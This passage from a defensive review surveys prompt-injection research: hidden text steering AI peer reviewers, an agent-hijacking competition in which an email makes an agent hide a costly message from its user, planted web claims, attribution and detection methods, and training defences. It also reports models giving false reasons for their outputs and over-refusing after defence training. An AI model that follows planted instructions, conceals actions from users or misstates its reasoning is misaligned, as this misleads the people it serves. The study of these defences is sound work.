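DeepSeek noticed the hidden text in most manuscripts and followed it in nearly all of them, so a reply that warns about hidden text can still give a verdict influenced by it. When Claude gave a warning, the hidden sentences succeeded much less often if they asked for acceptance (3 of 32 cases) than if they asked for rejection (67 of 148).

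The researchers did not resubmit the unchanged manuscripts, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model's decision changes by chance. But chance can't explain the largest effects. DeepSeek initially accepted 177 of the 180 manuscripts and rejected every one of them after the researchers added the sentence.

Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, had three small, older models review versions of a single invented urology paper. Hidden text raised the acceptance rate from 0% to nearly 100%. The text called the article excellent and recommended acceptance in the first person, as a reviewer might. Because it contained no command, a filter that looks for orders to a model could miss it. The hidden text also reduced the share of reviews that identified all the errors the researchers had put into the paper, from 18.9% to 8.5%.

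*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found a smaller effect. A general instruction to write a positive review raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21, and barely changed which topics the reviews discussed. But an average can hide large changes in a few papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers and looked only at those a model had first rated below 8 out of 10. Simple hidden instructions raised a substantial share of the low-scoring papers to ratings typical of accepted ones, but the effect differed sharply between model families.

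*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of resistance. In about 40,000 trials, models graded documents that contained hidden instructions, and most of the leading models of early 2026 were almost unaffected. The small, older GPT-4o mini was highly susceptible, and Gemini 3 Pro responded to wordy instructions at the beginning or in the middle of longer papers. Tomazini and colleagues tested models that were cheap or free to use in July and August 2025, so their 84% shouldn't be applied to the leading models of late 2026.

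Conference organisers have since used hidden text themselves. According to The Transmitter, a team at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 put hidden prompts into every submitted paper to catch reviewers who had a chatbot write their reviews. *IntraGuard* (2026) reports that the conference then rejected, without review, the submissions of 398 reviewers who had broken its rules. Planted text therefore affected real reviews, written with whatever assistants the reviewers used. We can't calculate a success rate from this number, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a chatbot that ignored the prompt.

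### A competition to hijack agents

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, organised a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, designed with British and US government institutes and several AI companies. The 464 participants attacked 13 leading models acting as agents that could use tools, write code or operate a computer. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. The Center for AI Safety describes one example in which a single email could make an agent conceal a financial message, which would cost the user $20,000.

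The participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several model families.

The overall rate of 3.2% is slightly below the 3.9% that Khodayari and colleagues found for plain text, although the participants were trying much harder. But the tasks were also harder, since an agent that carried out the attack and mentioned it to the user counted as a failure for the attacker. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is:

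$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

An attacker needs eight attempts for a better than even chance of success if each attempt has an 8.5% success rate, and 139 if the rate is 0.5%. Real attempts are not independent, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure and some scenarios may resist every attempt. The formula still shows why a low success rate per attempt offers little protection against someone who can test text privately and publish only the version that works.

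### Why success rates range from 0.2% to 100%

Part of the difference comes from the task. A reviewer asks the model for a verdict, and the hidden sentence supplies one, so following it resembles doing the task. Someone who asks for a summary doesn't expect random numbers, so the model has good reason to ignore a request for them. A shopping assistant is more like the peer-review test, because a customer who asks which kettle to buy also wants a verdict, and a planted sentence can name a kettle.

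Many of the injections on the web also never reach the model. About half are in the headers that a server sends with a page, and software that passes only the page's text to the model discards these. The same may apply to some of the 100 injections in the test, in which case the rate of 3.9% understates how often models obey an instruction that reaches them. In the peer-review tests, the researchers put the sentence into a file that the model had to read in full. Wanjura and colleagues' result for Gemini 3 Pro shows that position can matter even within such a file.

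Models differ greatly within the same test. In Tomazini and colleagues' first round, results ranged from 57% to 100%. Newer models usually resist familiar injections better, but size and general ability predict resistance poorly. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, large models followed injections in 1.2% of runs, twice the rate of medium-sized ones. In the Gray Swan competition, capability was only weakly related to resistance to attack.

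The attacker's effort may matter most. Most instructions planted on the web are stock phrases that model developers have known about since 2022 and can train against. Participants in the competition, by contrast, could see whether a model resisted their text and revise it accordingly. The commercial classifier Jev, described earlier, for example, withstood the common injections but not the suffixes found by a search.

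Given the low rates on the web, a stray instruction on a page that the kitchen shop's assistant retrieves will probably do nothing. But those rates are a poor guide to the risk from a competitor who has tested a sentence on that assistant. To estimate that risk, the shop has to write plausible sentences about kettles, put them into pages its assistant retrieves, and measure how much its answers change.

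### Planted claims that contain no instruction

A company can also publish text that contains no instruction and rely on the assistant to use it as evidence. This is harder to classify as an attack, since businesses normally praise their own products. Marketing firms now offer to make pages more likely to appear in the answers of AI search engines, a practice called generative engine optimisation. In the 2023 paper that introduced the term, Aggarwal and colleagues found that adding statistics, quotations and references to a page could raise its visibility by up to 40%. These additions can improve a page or only make it look better sourced.

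Peer review provides a cleaner test because researchers can hold a paper's scientific content fixed. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports that changes to presentation alone raise the scores that AI reviewers give. It calls hidden instructions "patchable security vulnerabilities" and the response to presentation a deeper fault in how models judge papers. A conference can scan for white text and remove it, but it can't prohibit authors from writing well. Earlier attempts to raise scores by rewriting needed many requests or had little effect. Kaneko's method, which the paper discusses, used a model's own scores to improve an abstract step by step and took more than 2,000 requests per paper.

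Reading the reviews may not reveal how presentation influences the scores. Li and colleagues found that nearly all of their 12 models criticised unclear writing less often than human reviewers did. For GPT-5-mini, the share of criticisms about clarity was 20 percentage points lower. If presentation raises the score, a model may be responding to a quality it rarely mentions. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different papers and methods.

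The effect of planted claims about real products is hard to measure, because a model may already know the product from its training or find the same claim on other pages. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* avoided this problem by inventing a pair of wireless earbuds and publishing a fake review page about them. Anything an assistant said about the earbuds had to come from that page or be made up. The page contained a hidden instruction, which one of the 12 assistants obeyed and three reported to the user. It also claimed openly, without a source, that the battery fails after about three months. The owner of the kitchen shop could run the same test with an invented kettle to see how readily the assistant repeats an unsupported claim.

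The invented product is also the easiest case for a planted claim, because no other page contradicts the claim. The one-sided documents that Yang and colleagues added had more effect when they made up a larger share of the material, and a few pages may be a large share of what has been written about a new kettle, a local election or an obscure rumour.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The same question is at the centre of a dispute about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish millions of pro-Kremlin articles a year in dozens of languages. Because the sites have few human readers, the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested in early 2025 that the articles were meant for language models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

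In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* that they had tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of the answers. About 8% of the answers referred to Pravda websites, mostly in reply to questions on which more reliable sources had published little. The researchers concluded that the results reflected gaps in the available information and did not show successful manipulation.

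Much of the difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, assuming the claim was true, and posing as someone who wanted help spreading it. Its figure therefore includes answers to requests for the false story. That is a reasonable test of a chatbot's safeguards, but it overstates what an ordinary user would see. The lower figure is closer to ordinary use, although it depends on how many of the questions concern subjects that other publishers have neglected.

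Neither test can show what the network's articles caused, because neither compared the chatbots' answers with a baseline in which the articles did not exist. A chatbot could have learned the same claim from Russian state media, which the network copies. The tests also don't distinguish between Pravda articles that a chatbot found through a web search and those in its training data. A developer can stop the effect of the search results by excluding the site, but this doesn't change models that have already learned from the articles.

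If gaps in reliable coverage explain the effect, it should be strong on obscure claims and almost absent on subjects that many reliable sources cover. An investigator can test this by asking about both kinds of subject with web search on and off. Confirming the explanation wouldn't rule out deliberate manipulation, because a propagandist can look for neglected subjects and publish about them first.

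## Finding and removing the passage responsible

Suppose tests show that the kitchen shop's assistant recommends the Tarn to one customer in 70% of conversations and to other customers in 30%. To find the text behind the difference, the shop can take parts out of this customer's context and ask again:

1. Save the full context as the model received it, with the system prompt, the memory, the retrieved pages and the earlier turns. Save the text of each page, not just its address, because the page may change.
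2. Ask the same question in a fresh conversation with the memory switched off. If the rate falls, the cause is in the memory or the earlier turns.
3. Restore everything, then remove one source at a time. Use the saved pages for this, because a live search would fill the gap with another page.
4. Split the responsible source into parts and repeat the test until one passage remains.
5. Delete that passage where it is stored and run the original test again.

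### Five sources, one cause

The shop collects 100 answers with the full context and 100 with each source removed:

| Source removed | Answers recommending the Tarn |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| System prompt | 67% |
| Memory | 30% |
| Earlier turns | 72% |
| Independent review | 66% |
| Maker's product page | 69% |

With 100 answers per row, two rates can easily differ by up to 13 percentage points by chance. The 4-point drop without the review could therefore be due to chance, but the 40-point drop without the memory is well outside that range.

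If the memory holds eight notes and one of them is responsible, the shop can find it in three rounds by removing four notes, then two, then one. It should then add that note alone to another customer's context. If the rate rises there too, the note can cause the shift by itself. Removing text also shortens the context, so the shop should replace a long source with neutral text of the same length.

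### Two passages that say the same thing

Now suppose the memory is harmless, and the review and the product page both call the Tarn the quietest kettle on the market:

| Sources removed | Answers recommending the Tarn |
|---|---|
| Neither | 70% |
| Review only | 70% |
| Product page only | 70% |
| Both | 30% |

Removing one source at a time would wrongly suggest that neither page affected the answer. The shop can detect this error by removing sources in pairs, which takes ten more tests with five sources, or by testing with only one source present at a time.

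Testing each source alone has the opposite weakness, because it can miss sources that affect the answer only in combination. In an example from *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a model needs two sentences, that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie, to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. Neither sentence has much effect by itself.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, handles both situations. It adds the sources in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result when added. Whichever kettle page comes first raises the rate by 40 points, and the second adds nothing, so each page scores ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 = 20 points. But the number of combinations doubles with every source, so calculating the value exactly is impractical for a context with hundreds of passages.

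### Removing passages at random

Automated context attribution estimates each passage's contribution from a limited number of combinations. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in four steps:

1. Keep the answer under investigation and divide the context into passages, such as sentences.
2. Choose many random subsets, in which each passage has an even chance of staying.
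3. For each subset, compute the probability that the model would write the same answer.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the log odds of the answer from the passages present.

With $v_i = 1$ if passage $i$ is present and $v_i = 0$ if it is not, the formula is:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the passage's score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits the common case where only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

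Random removal also helps with duplicates. The average rate is 70% when the review is present. When the review is absent, the product page is present half the time, so the average is 50%. The review therefore gets a weight of 20 percentage points, compared with zero when only the review was removed. But the weight shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. With five equivalent passages, the other four are all absent in only one of 16 subsets, so each passage gets a weight of 2.5 points.

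The original method explains one answer. To explain a shift, a tester should instead use the log odds of recommending the Tarn and average the weights over many questions.

### Accuracy and cost on planted text

Wang, Zou and colleagues reduce the computation with TracLLM, which scores groups of passages, discards the lower-scoring half, splits the rest and repeats. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use the model's attention weights instead. For each passage, they average the weights of the five tokens that the answer attends to most. They repeat this over 30 random subsets of the passages because passages with the same message divide the attention between them.

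They compared these methods on two kinds of planted text. In the first, five copies of an instruction sat in documents of about 11,000 words. In the second, up to five passages with false claims were among 50 that a search had retrieved. Each method named five passages, and precision is the share of those that really contained planted text:

| Method | Instructions: precision | Instructions: seconds | False claims: precision | False claims: seconds |
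|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 17% | 192 | 27% | 27 |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 22% | 2 | 68% | 1 |
| Test each passage alone | 94% | 4 | 77% | 2 |
| ContextCite, with 500 subsets | 72% | 411 | 74% | 170 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 | 80% | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 22 | 95% | 8 |

Removing one passage at a time worked poorly because the model kept giving the same answer based on the other copies. For instructions, testing each passage alone works nearly as well as the best method and takes much less compute, so it is a sensible first check.

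Removing the passages that AttnTrace found also eliminated most of the effect. In a test with three copies of a planted instruction, the planted answer appeared 77% of the time before the removal and 1% afterwards. In a test with planted false claims, the rate fell from 49% to 4%, which is about the rate without any planted text. About three in ten of the passages removed in the first test had not been planted, so someone should check the passages before deleting them permanently.

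AttnTrace needs the model's attention weights, so the researchers fed commercial models' answers to a small Llama model and traced them there. This worked even for GPT-5, whose rate of planted answers fell from 60% to zero. They also had GPT-4o mini review a real paper of 18,350 words that contained a hidden request for praise. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the passage containing that request first.

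All these tests began with a known wrong answer that the planted text almost fully determined. A phrase that raises a recommendation rate from 20% to 25% would be harder to find, and the studies don't show how much harder.

Fitted formulas like ContextCite's also have no guarantee of accuracy. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a method that estimates the effect of removing each token. The number of model evaluations required depends on the desired accuracy, not on the length of the context. The proof assumes that the combined effects of many tokens fade quickly, and the experiments supporting this assumption used a one-billion-parameter model. The method also shares the problem with duplicates, because it estimates the effect of removing one token while keeping everything else.

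When the model is an agent, the investigator has to explain an action, such as a payment. The same payment could result from the user's request or from a planted instruction, and reading the text can't always show which. *AgentSentry* (2026) therefore reruns the step that follows a tool returning outside text, while holding the rest of the agent's state fixed.

### Detectors that read the text first

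Attribution starts after something has gone wrong, while a detector is meant to prevent the problem by checking outside text before the model reads it. Most detectors are small classifiers that score each text from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles an injection. The software blocks texts that score above a threshold.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents receive from their tools. At the default thresholds, they flagged from none to over 90% of harmless texts, depending on the detector. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest score to a message confirming a password change.

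Liu then set each threshold so that only 1% of harmless texts would trigger an alarm. PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in one benchmark but 2% in another. Its training data included more than a thousand examples from the first benchmark. The best detector, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% and 100% on two agent benchmarks that shared no text with the training data Liu could check. Horizon-Labs had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool output, so the form of the training text seems to matter more than the particular attacks. A shop choosing a detector should test it on the pages its own assistant retrieves.

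Detectors can also fail on long documents. When *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on scientific papers, three flagged every harmless paper and two missed every paper containing an injection.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if injections are rare. With $\pi$ for the share of texts that contain an injection, $r$ for the share of injections caught and $f$ for the share of harmless texts flagged:

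$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies this to a million texts, using a detector that catches 82% of injections and flags 1% of harmless texts:

| Injected texts | Injections caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 82,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,200 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 820 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 124,000 | 7 | 10,000 | 0.07% |

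The last row uses the rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured on the web, and that rate is probably an underestimate. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector would have to reduce its false alarms to 0.08% of harmless texts for half of its alarms to be real.

Shire and Kim (2026) made the same calculation in *PIDS-Bench* for a detector that did very well on a standard test. The share of its alarms that were real fell from 89% when one text in ten contained an injection to 7% when one in a thousand did. Monitoring an agent's whole run has the same problem. At an attack rate of 2%, one detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) produced about 12 false alerts for every real one.

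False alarms are also more common on some kinds of harmless text than on others. Shire and Kim's detector flagged 31% of a set of harmless texts on security topics from public collections. Extra training on harmless examples that the researchers had prepared cut false alarms on similar texts from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public texts stayed at 31%.

How much false alarms matter depends on how they are handled. A shopping assistant that automatically drops 1% of harmless pages loses little, because it can use other pages. A security team that has to read 10,000 false alarms will soon stop reading them.

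Combining attribution with detection reduces false alarms. If attribution has narrowed the search to three passages and one of them contains an injection, about 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Wang, Geng and colleagues tried this with the detector DataSentinel, which had flagged every long document. When they gave it only the three most influential passages, its false alarm rate fell to 6%, but it then missed up to 21% of the injections.

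### Mild wording and plain claims

Detectors work best on text that looks like an attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) placed a harmless-sounding instruction in an ordinary document, and three detectors gave it average scores of 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003. Two of them responded mainly to harmful content, which the instruction didn't contain. Liu also asked a general-purpose model whether a text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The model caught only 1% of the injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu's question focused on actions, so a broader one might catch more, probably with more false alarms.

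A plain claim contains no instruction for a detector to find. Either an honest reviewer or the manufacturer could write "The Tarn is the quietest kettle we tested", so a detector that blocked the sentence would also block honest reviews.

Determined attackers also get past published detectors, so the catch rates above are upper limits.

### Checks for users and security teams

A user can run a removal test without special software by asking the question several times with memory on and several times in a new conversation with memory off. The user should also check the assistant's stored memories for notes they don't remember creating, especially ones that recommend a company or call it a trusted source. They should copy a suspicious note before deleting it so that someone can trace it later, then start a new conversation, because the old one still contains answers influenced by the note.

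Microsoft found companies planting such notes through links, and it also recommends checking where a link leads before clicking it. In links that open an assistant, the planted request usually follows "q=" or "prompt=" in the address.

Security teams can search for these links across a whole organisation. Microsoft suggests looking for URLs that point to AI assistants and contain words such as "remember", "trusted source", "in future conversations", "authoritative source" or "citation". It provides ready-made searches that cover up to 30 days of emails, Teams messages and recorded clicks. The same search works on browser histories and web traffic logs.

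A match in an email shows only that somebody received the link. A recorded click is stronger evidence, but the assistant may have ignored the request, so the team still has to check the memories the assistant saved for that person. The search also misses requests that use other words and notes that arrived through a document or a web page.

### Asking the assistant why

Microsoft also advises users to ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. Users can check the references, but the explanation is weaker evidence because the steering text is still in the model's context and could influence the explanation too.

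Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested such explanations on three open reasoning models. They asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and edited the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, adding a reason to leave out an obvious name. This reduced the share of lists containing the name from over 99% to between 7 and 44%, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing.

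The models admitted the inserted reason in 1%, 5% and 18% of cases when it was absurd, such as hatred of humans, and in 14%, 35% and 71% when it sounded reasonable. When they didn't admit it, they usually gave a different, respectable reason, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields.

These figures may not apply to a planted memory or web page, because Hao and colleagues inserted the reason into the model's own reasoning. When they put the same text in the user's prompt, a model described it as the user's wish. An assistant might therefore say it recommended the Tarn because the customer prefers it. A customer who never said so has good cause to check the stored memories.

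The poor results for citations in the table above are another reason for caution, although they come from a small model. If an assistant names a suspicious note or page, the user can remove it to test whether it affected the answer. The user needs the same test to rule out a note or page that the assistant leaves out of a sensible explanation.

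## Training models to weigh text by its source

Deleting a passage fixes only that context, and the next planted passage can steer the model just as easily. Developers can also train the model so that a text's influence depends on who supplied it or whether it is relevant to the question.

### A ranking for conflicting instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that prompt injections work because models often give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. They proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, then tool outputs, an early version of the order of precedence in OpenAI's message format.

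The priority order matters only when instructions conflict. If a customer of the kitchen shop asks for an answer in Spanish, the assistant should comply, because nothing in the system prompt forbids it. If a web page contains an instruction to ignore the customer, the assistant should answer as if that instruction weren't there.

To make training examples with compatible instructions, the researchers had a model write a request with several parts, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split it up. They placed the parts at different ranks and trained the target model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they added a low-ranking instruction and trained the target model to give the answer it would have given without that instruction.

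To get realistic conflicts in web pages, the researchers trained a second model to write instructions that fooled the first. One successful instruction was a polite request to include a link to a certain website, which is more like advertising than theft. They trained the first model to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool output.

Wallace and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained with and without these examples. The examples improved robustness by up to 63% in the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, such as jailbreaks. Describing the ranking in a system message helped much less. The trained model also refused harmless requests more often, mainly simple questions about its system prompt and requests that looked like jailbreaks.

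### OpenAI's version of 2026

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe later work at OpenAI on the current order, which includes developer messages. They define the ranking as a procedure that narrows down the acceptable responses. It starts with the set $B_0$ of all possible responses and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. With $C_i$ for the responses that satisfy the instructions of role $i$:

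$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if at least one response is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An instruction therefore counts only if some response can satisfy both it and everything ranked above it.

Training uses easy tasks, such as never writing a certain word, so that a failure reflects the conflict between instructions. A short program can also check the response. An attacking model writes a low-ranking message, sees whether GPT-5-Mini broke the rule, and revises the message a limited number of times. Training then rewards GPT-5-Mini for keeping the rule. As GPT-5-Mini improves, the attacker has to find messages that are harder to resist.

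A model can pass tasks about keeping a password secret just by refusing whenever it sees a password. Guo and colleagues therefore included tasks in which the password is declared non-confidential and a refusal counts as a failure. Without these added tasks, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

Training on all the tasks raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The share of prompt injections that the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on a fixed set from OpenAI, and from 88% to 91% on a public set. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bonus for success. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 instead of 33). Scores in science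 and mathematics barely changed, but the share of chat answers that beat those of an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking of instructions to five levels and takes the severity of a violation into account during training. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) produces the preferred and rejected answers by running a short program for each of two text-processing instructions, so a model doesn't have to write them.

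### Separate fields for instructions and data

A ranking is useful only if the model can tell which source a text came from. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, built a system for this around a simpler division, between the developer's instruction and the data it applies to:

1. The application sends the instruction and the data in separate fields.
2. The software marks the start of each field with tokens reserved for that purpose and deletes any imitation of them from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, since removing one marker can join the text around it into another.
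3. Half of the training examples are ordinary. In the rest, the data field contains an extra instruction borrowed from another example, unless the example has no data. The correct answer always responds to the instruction in the proper field.

The researchers tested this training on two open models with 7 billion parameters, Llama and Mistral. The best handwritten attacks succeeded 96% of the time without the training, and none succeeded more than 2% of the time with it. Attacks that a program had optimised for each case still succeeded 56 to 58% of the time, down from 97 to 99%. The training had little effect on usefulness. A judge preferred Llama's answers to a reference model's 67.6% of the time, up from 67.2%, and Mistral's 78.7% of the time, down from 80.0%.

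### Learning from the wrong answer as well

StruQ trains on good answers only. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, added the answer an attacker would want, so that the model also learns what to avoid. Each example has an input $x$ with an injected instruction, a good answer $y_w$ that responds to the real instruction, and a bad answer $y_l$ that responds to the injected one. Training lowers this loss:

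$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. At the start, $p$ equals $p_0$, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If training raises the log probability of the good answer by 10 and lowers that of the bad one by 10, the bracket becomes 20 and the loss falls to 0.13.

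The original SecAlign paper reported that handwritten attacks never succeeded, that optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, and that the models remained about as useful as before. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, then tested the method on larger models and harder tasks, and found that it could make a model much less useful. One test was AgentDojo, in which an agent uses tools to complete tasks such as reading a landlord's notice and adjusting a rent payment. SecAlign cut the share of these tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed from 59.8% to 6.2%.

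The team traced much of the damage to the injected instructions always coming at the end of the data, which had taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's context, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the model gave an empty reply. Placing about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the data removed this shortcut. The team also replaced the target answers, which came from an outdated model, with answers the model being trained had written before the training.

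With both changes, the model lost at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight measures of usefulness. Its completion rate on AgentDojo tasks rose to 84.5%, but that gain is specific to this Llama model, which had often failed to call a tool or got stuck in a loop. In the more typical case of Qwen3.6-27B, the completion rate fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, while the success rate of attacks fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

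The trained Llama model could also still process instructions in data. When the researchers asked it to reword sentences such as commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% before training. But optimised attacks succeeded in 47.1% of cases, only slightly less often than against SecAlign (53.8%).

Two successors target that weakness. For each training example, *SecPO* (2026) uses one model to propose several injections and another to judge which works best against the current version of the model being trained. This takes 18 hours on 16 processors for a model with 8 billion parameters, whereas Meta-SecAlign takes half an hour on eight. *SecOPD* (2026) gives feedback on each token instead of the whole answer, encouraging tokens that fit the clean context and suppressing those that appear only because of the injection. The paper reports that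 the strongest adaptive attack it tested succeeded about a tenth as often as it did against the previous best defence.

### A mark on every token

Reserved markers appear only at the start of a field, and Ye and colleagues found that text that sounds like a user can influence the model more than such a label. *ASIDE* instead rotates the embedding of every token in the data field by 90 degrees, taking its numbers in pairs and replacing each pair $(a, b)$ with $(-b, a)$. The rotation preserves the distances between data tokens, and so their relations in meaning, but moves them all away from the same words used as instructions.

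The rotation adds no parameters, and an outsider can't undo it by choosing different words, because the software applies it based on which field the text is in. After ordinary instruction tuning with the rotation, and no training on attacks, models separated instructions from data better and resisted more injections, with no loss of usefulness in the paper's tests. The developer has to tune the model with the rotation in place, so the kitchen shop can't add it to a commercial model it rents.

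### How well leading models resist

Chen and colleagues ran the tests for *Meta-SecAlign* on commercial models as well:

| Model | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | Extra instructions in a text that the model followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
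| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 0.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 2.3% | 74.6% |

The last column comes from SEP, a set of about 9,100 texts, each with its own harmless extra instruction. The researchers tried six versions of each injection and counted a success if any of them worked, so the rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt. The commercial services may also include defences outside the model, and newer models have replaced these two.

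The last two columns still differ greatly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro almost never made a harmful tool call for an attacker, but they followed most of the harmless-looking instructions in a text. A company that wants a model to mention its kettle more often only needs the model to follow harmless-looking instructions. A low attack success rate for agents is therefore weak evidence that a model resists steering.

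GPT-5 also did worse on SEP than the older GPT-4o, which followed 37.4% of the instructions. Among three Llama models without the defence, the most capable was the most vulnerable on every injection test in the comparison. Better instruction following seems to make a model more likely to follow injected instructions too, unless its developer trains it not to.

### Giving the same answer with and without a cue

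In consistency training, a developer takes a question, adds a cue that shouldn't affect the answer, and trains the model to respond as it does to the question alone. This method doesn't require ranking sources. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

The first, bias-augmented consistency training, works on the text of the answer. The model before training, $p_0$, answers the clean question, and the training then makes that answer $y$ more likely when the cue is present:

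$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(y \mid \text{question with cue}), \qquad y \text{ drawn from } p_0(\,\cdot \mid \text{question alone})$$

The other version, activation consistency training, pulls the model's internal running vectors for the prompt with the cue towards those for the clean prompt, at the tokens that both prompts share at the end. A preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B suggested that this could work. When the researchers copied the clean vectors into the prompt with the cue at every layer, the model resisted a user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time instead of 49%.

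In one set of experiments, the cue was a user's preference for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In the other, it was a jailbreak wrapped around a harmful request that the model refused when asked directly. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, were:

| Training | Resisted the wrong suggestion | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
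| None | 86.0% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| On answers | 89.2% | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| On activations | 86.7% | 38.1% | 88.3% |

The last two columns average two tests each. Gemini had little room to improve on wrong suggestions, but either method raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 67.8% to about 80%, and its general knowledge score rose slightly. For jailbreaks, training on answers blocked more attacks but also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Those requests again looked dangerous, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding acceptable requests to the training examples would reduce mistaken refusals.

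Training on the model's own answers matters here, as it did in *Meta-SecAlign*. When the researchers trained Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its score on the general knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

### Why this suits unrelated phrases

Ranking sources can't do much about the phrase "better safe than sorry" in a sentence about hot pans. The phrase is in the system prompt, which already has a high rank, and it contains no instruction that conflicts with a question about insurance. In the procedure that Guo and colleagues define, the set of acceptable responses still includes both advice to buy the insurance and advice to skip it, just as it would without the phrase. The ranking doesn't determine how often the model should choose each.

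Consistency training acts on exactly that choice. Suppose the assistant recommends insurance in 20% of conversations without the phrase and in a share $q$ of conversations with it. Over many sampled answers, the part of the loss that depends on this choice is:

$$-0.2 \ln q - 0.8 \ln(1-q)$$

It is lowest when $q$ is 0.2, which means the phrase no longer has any effect. The developer doesn't need to know which latent concept caused the shift or which answer is right.

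The same formula suggests that small shifts give a much weaker training signal than large ones, so they would probably need many more examples. At $q = 0.25$, the loss is only 0.007 above its minimum, compared with about 1.1 for a model that always refuses a plain request but complies 68% of the time when a jailbreak is added. Irpan and colleagues tested opinions and jailbreaks, not everyday phrases, so how much the training helps with stray phrases is still unknown.

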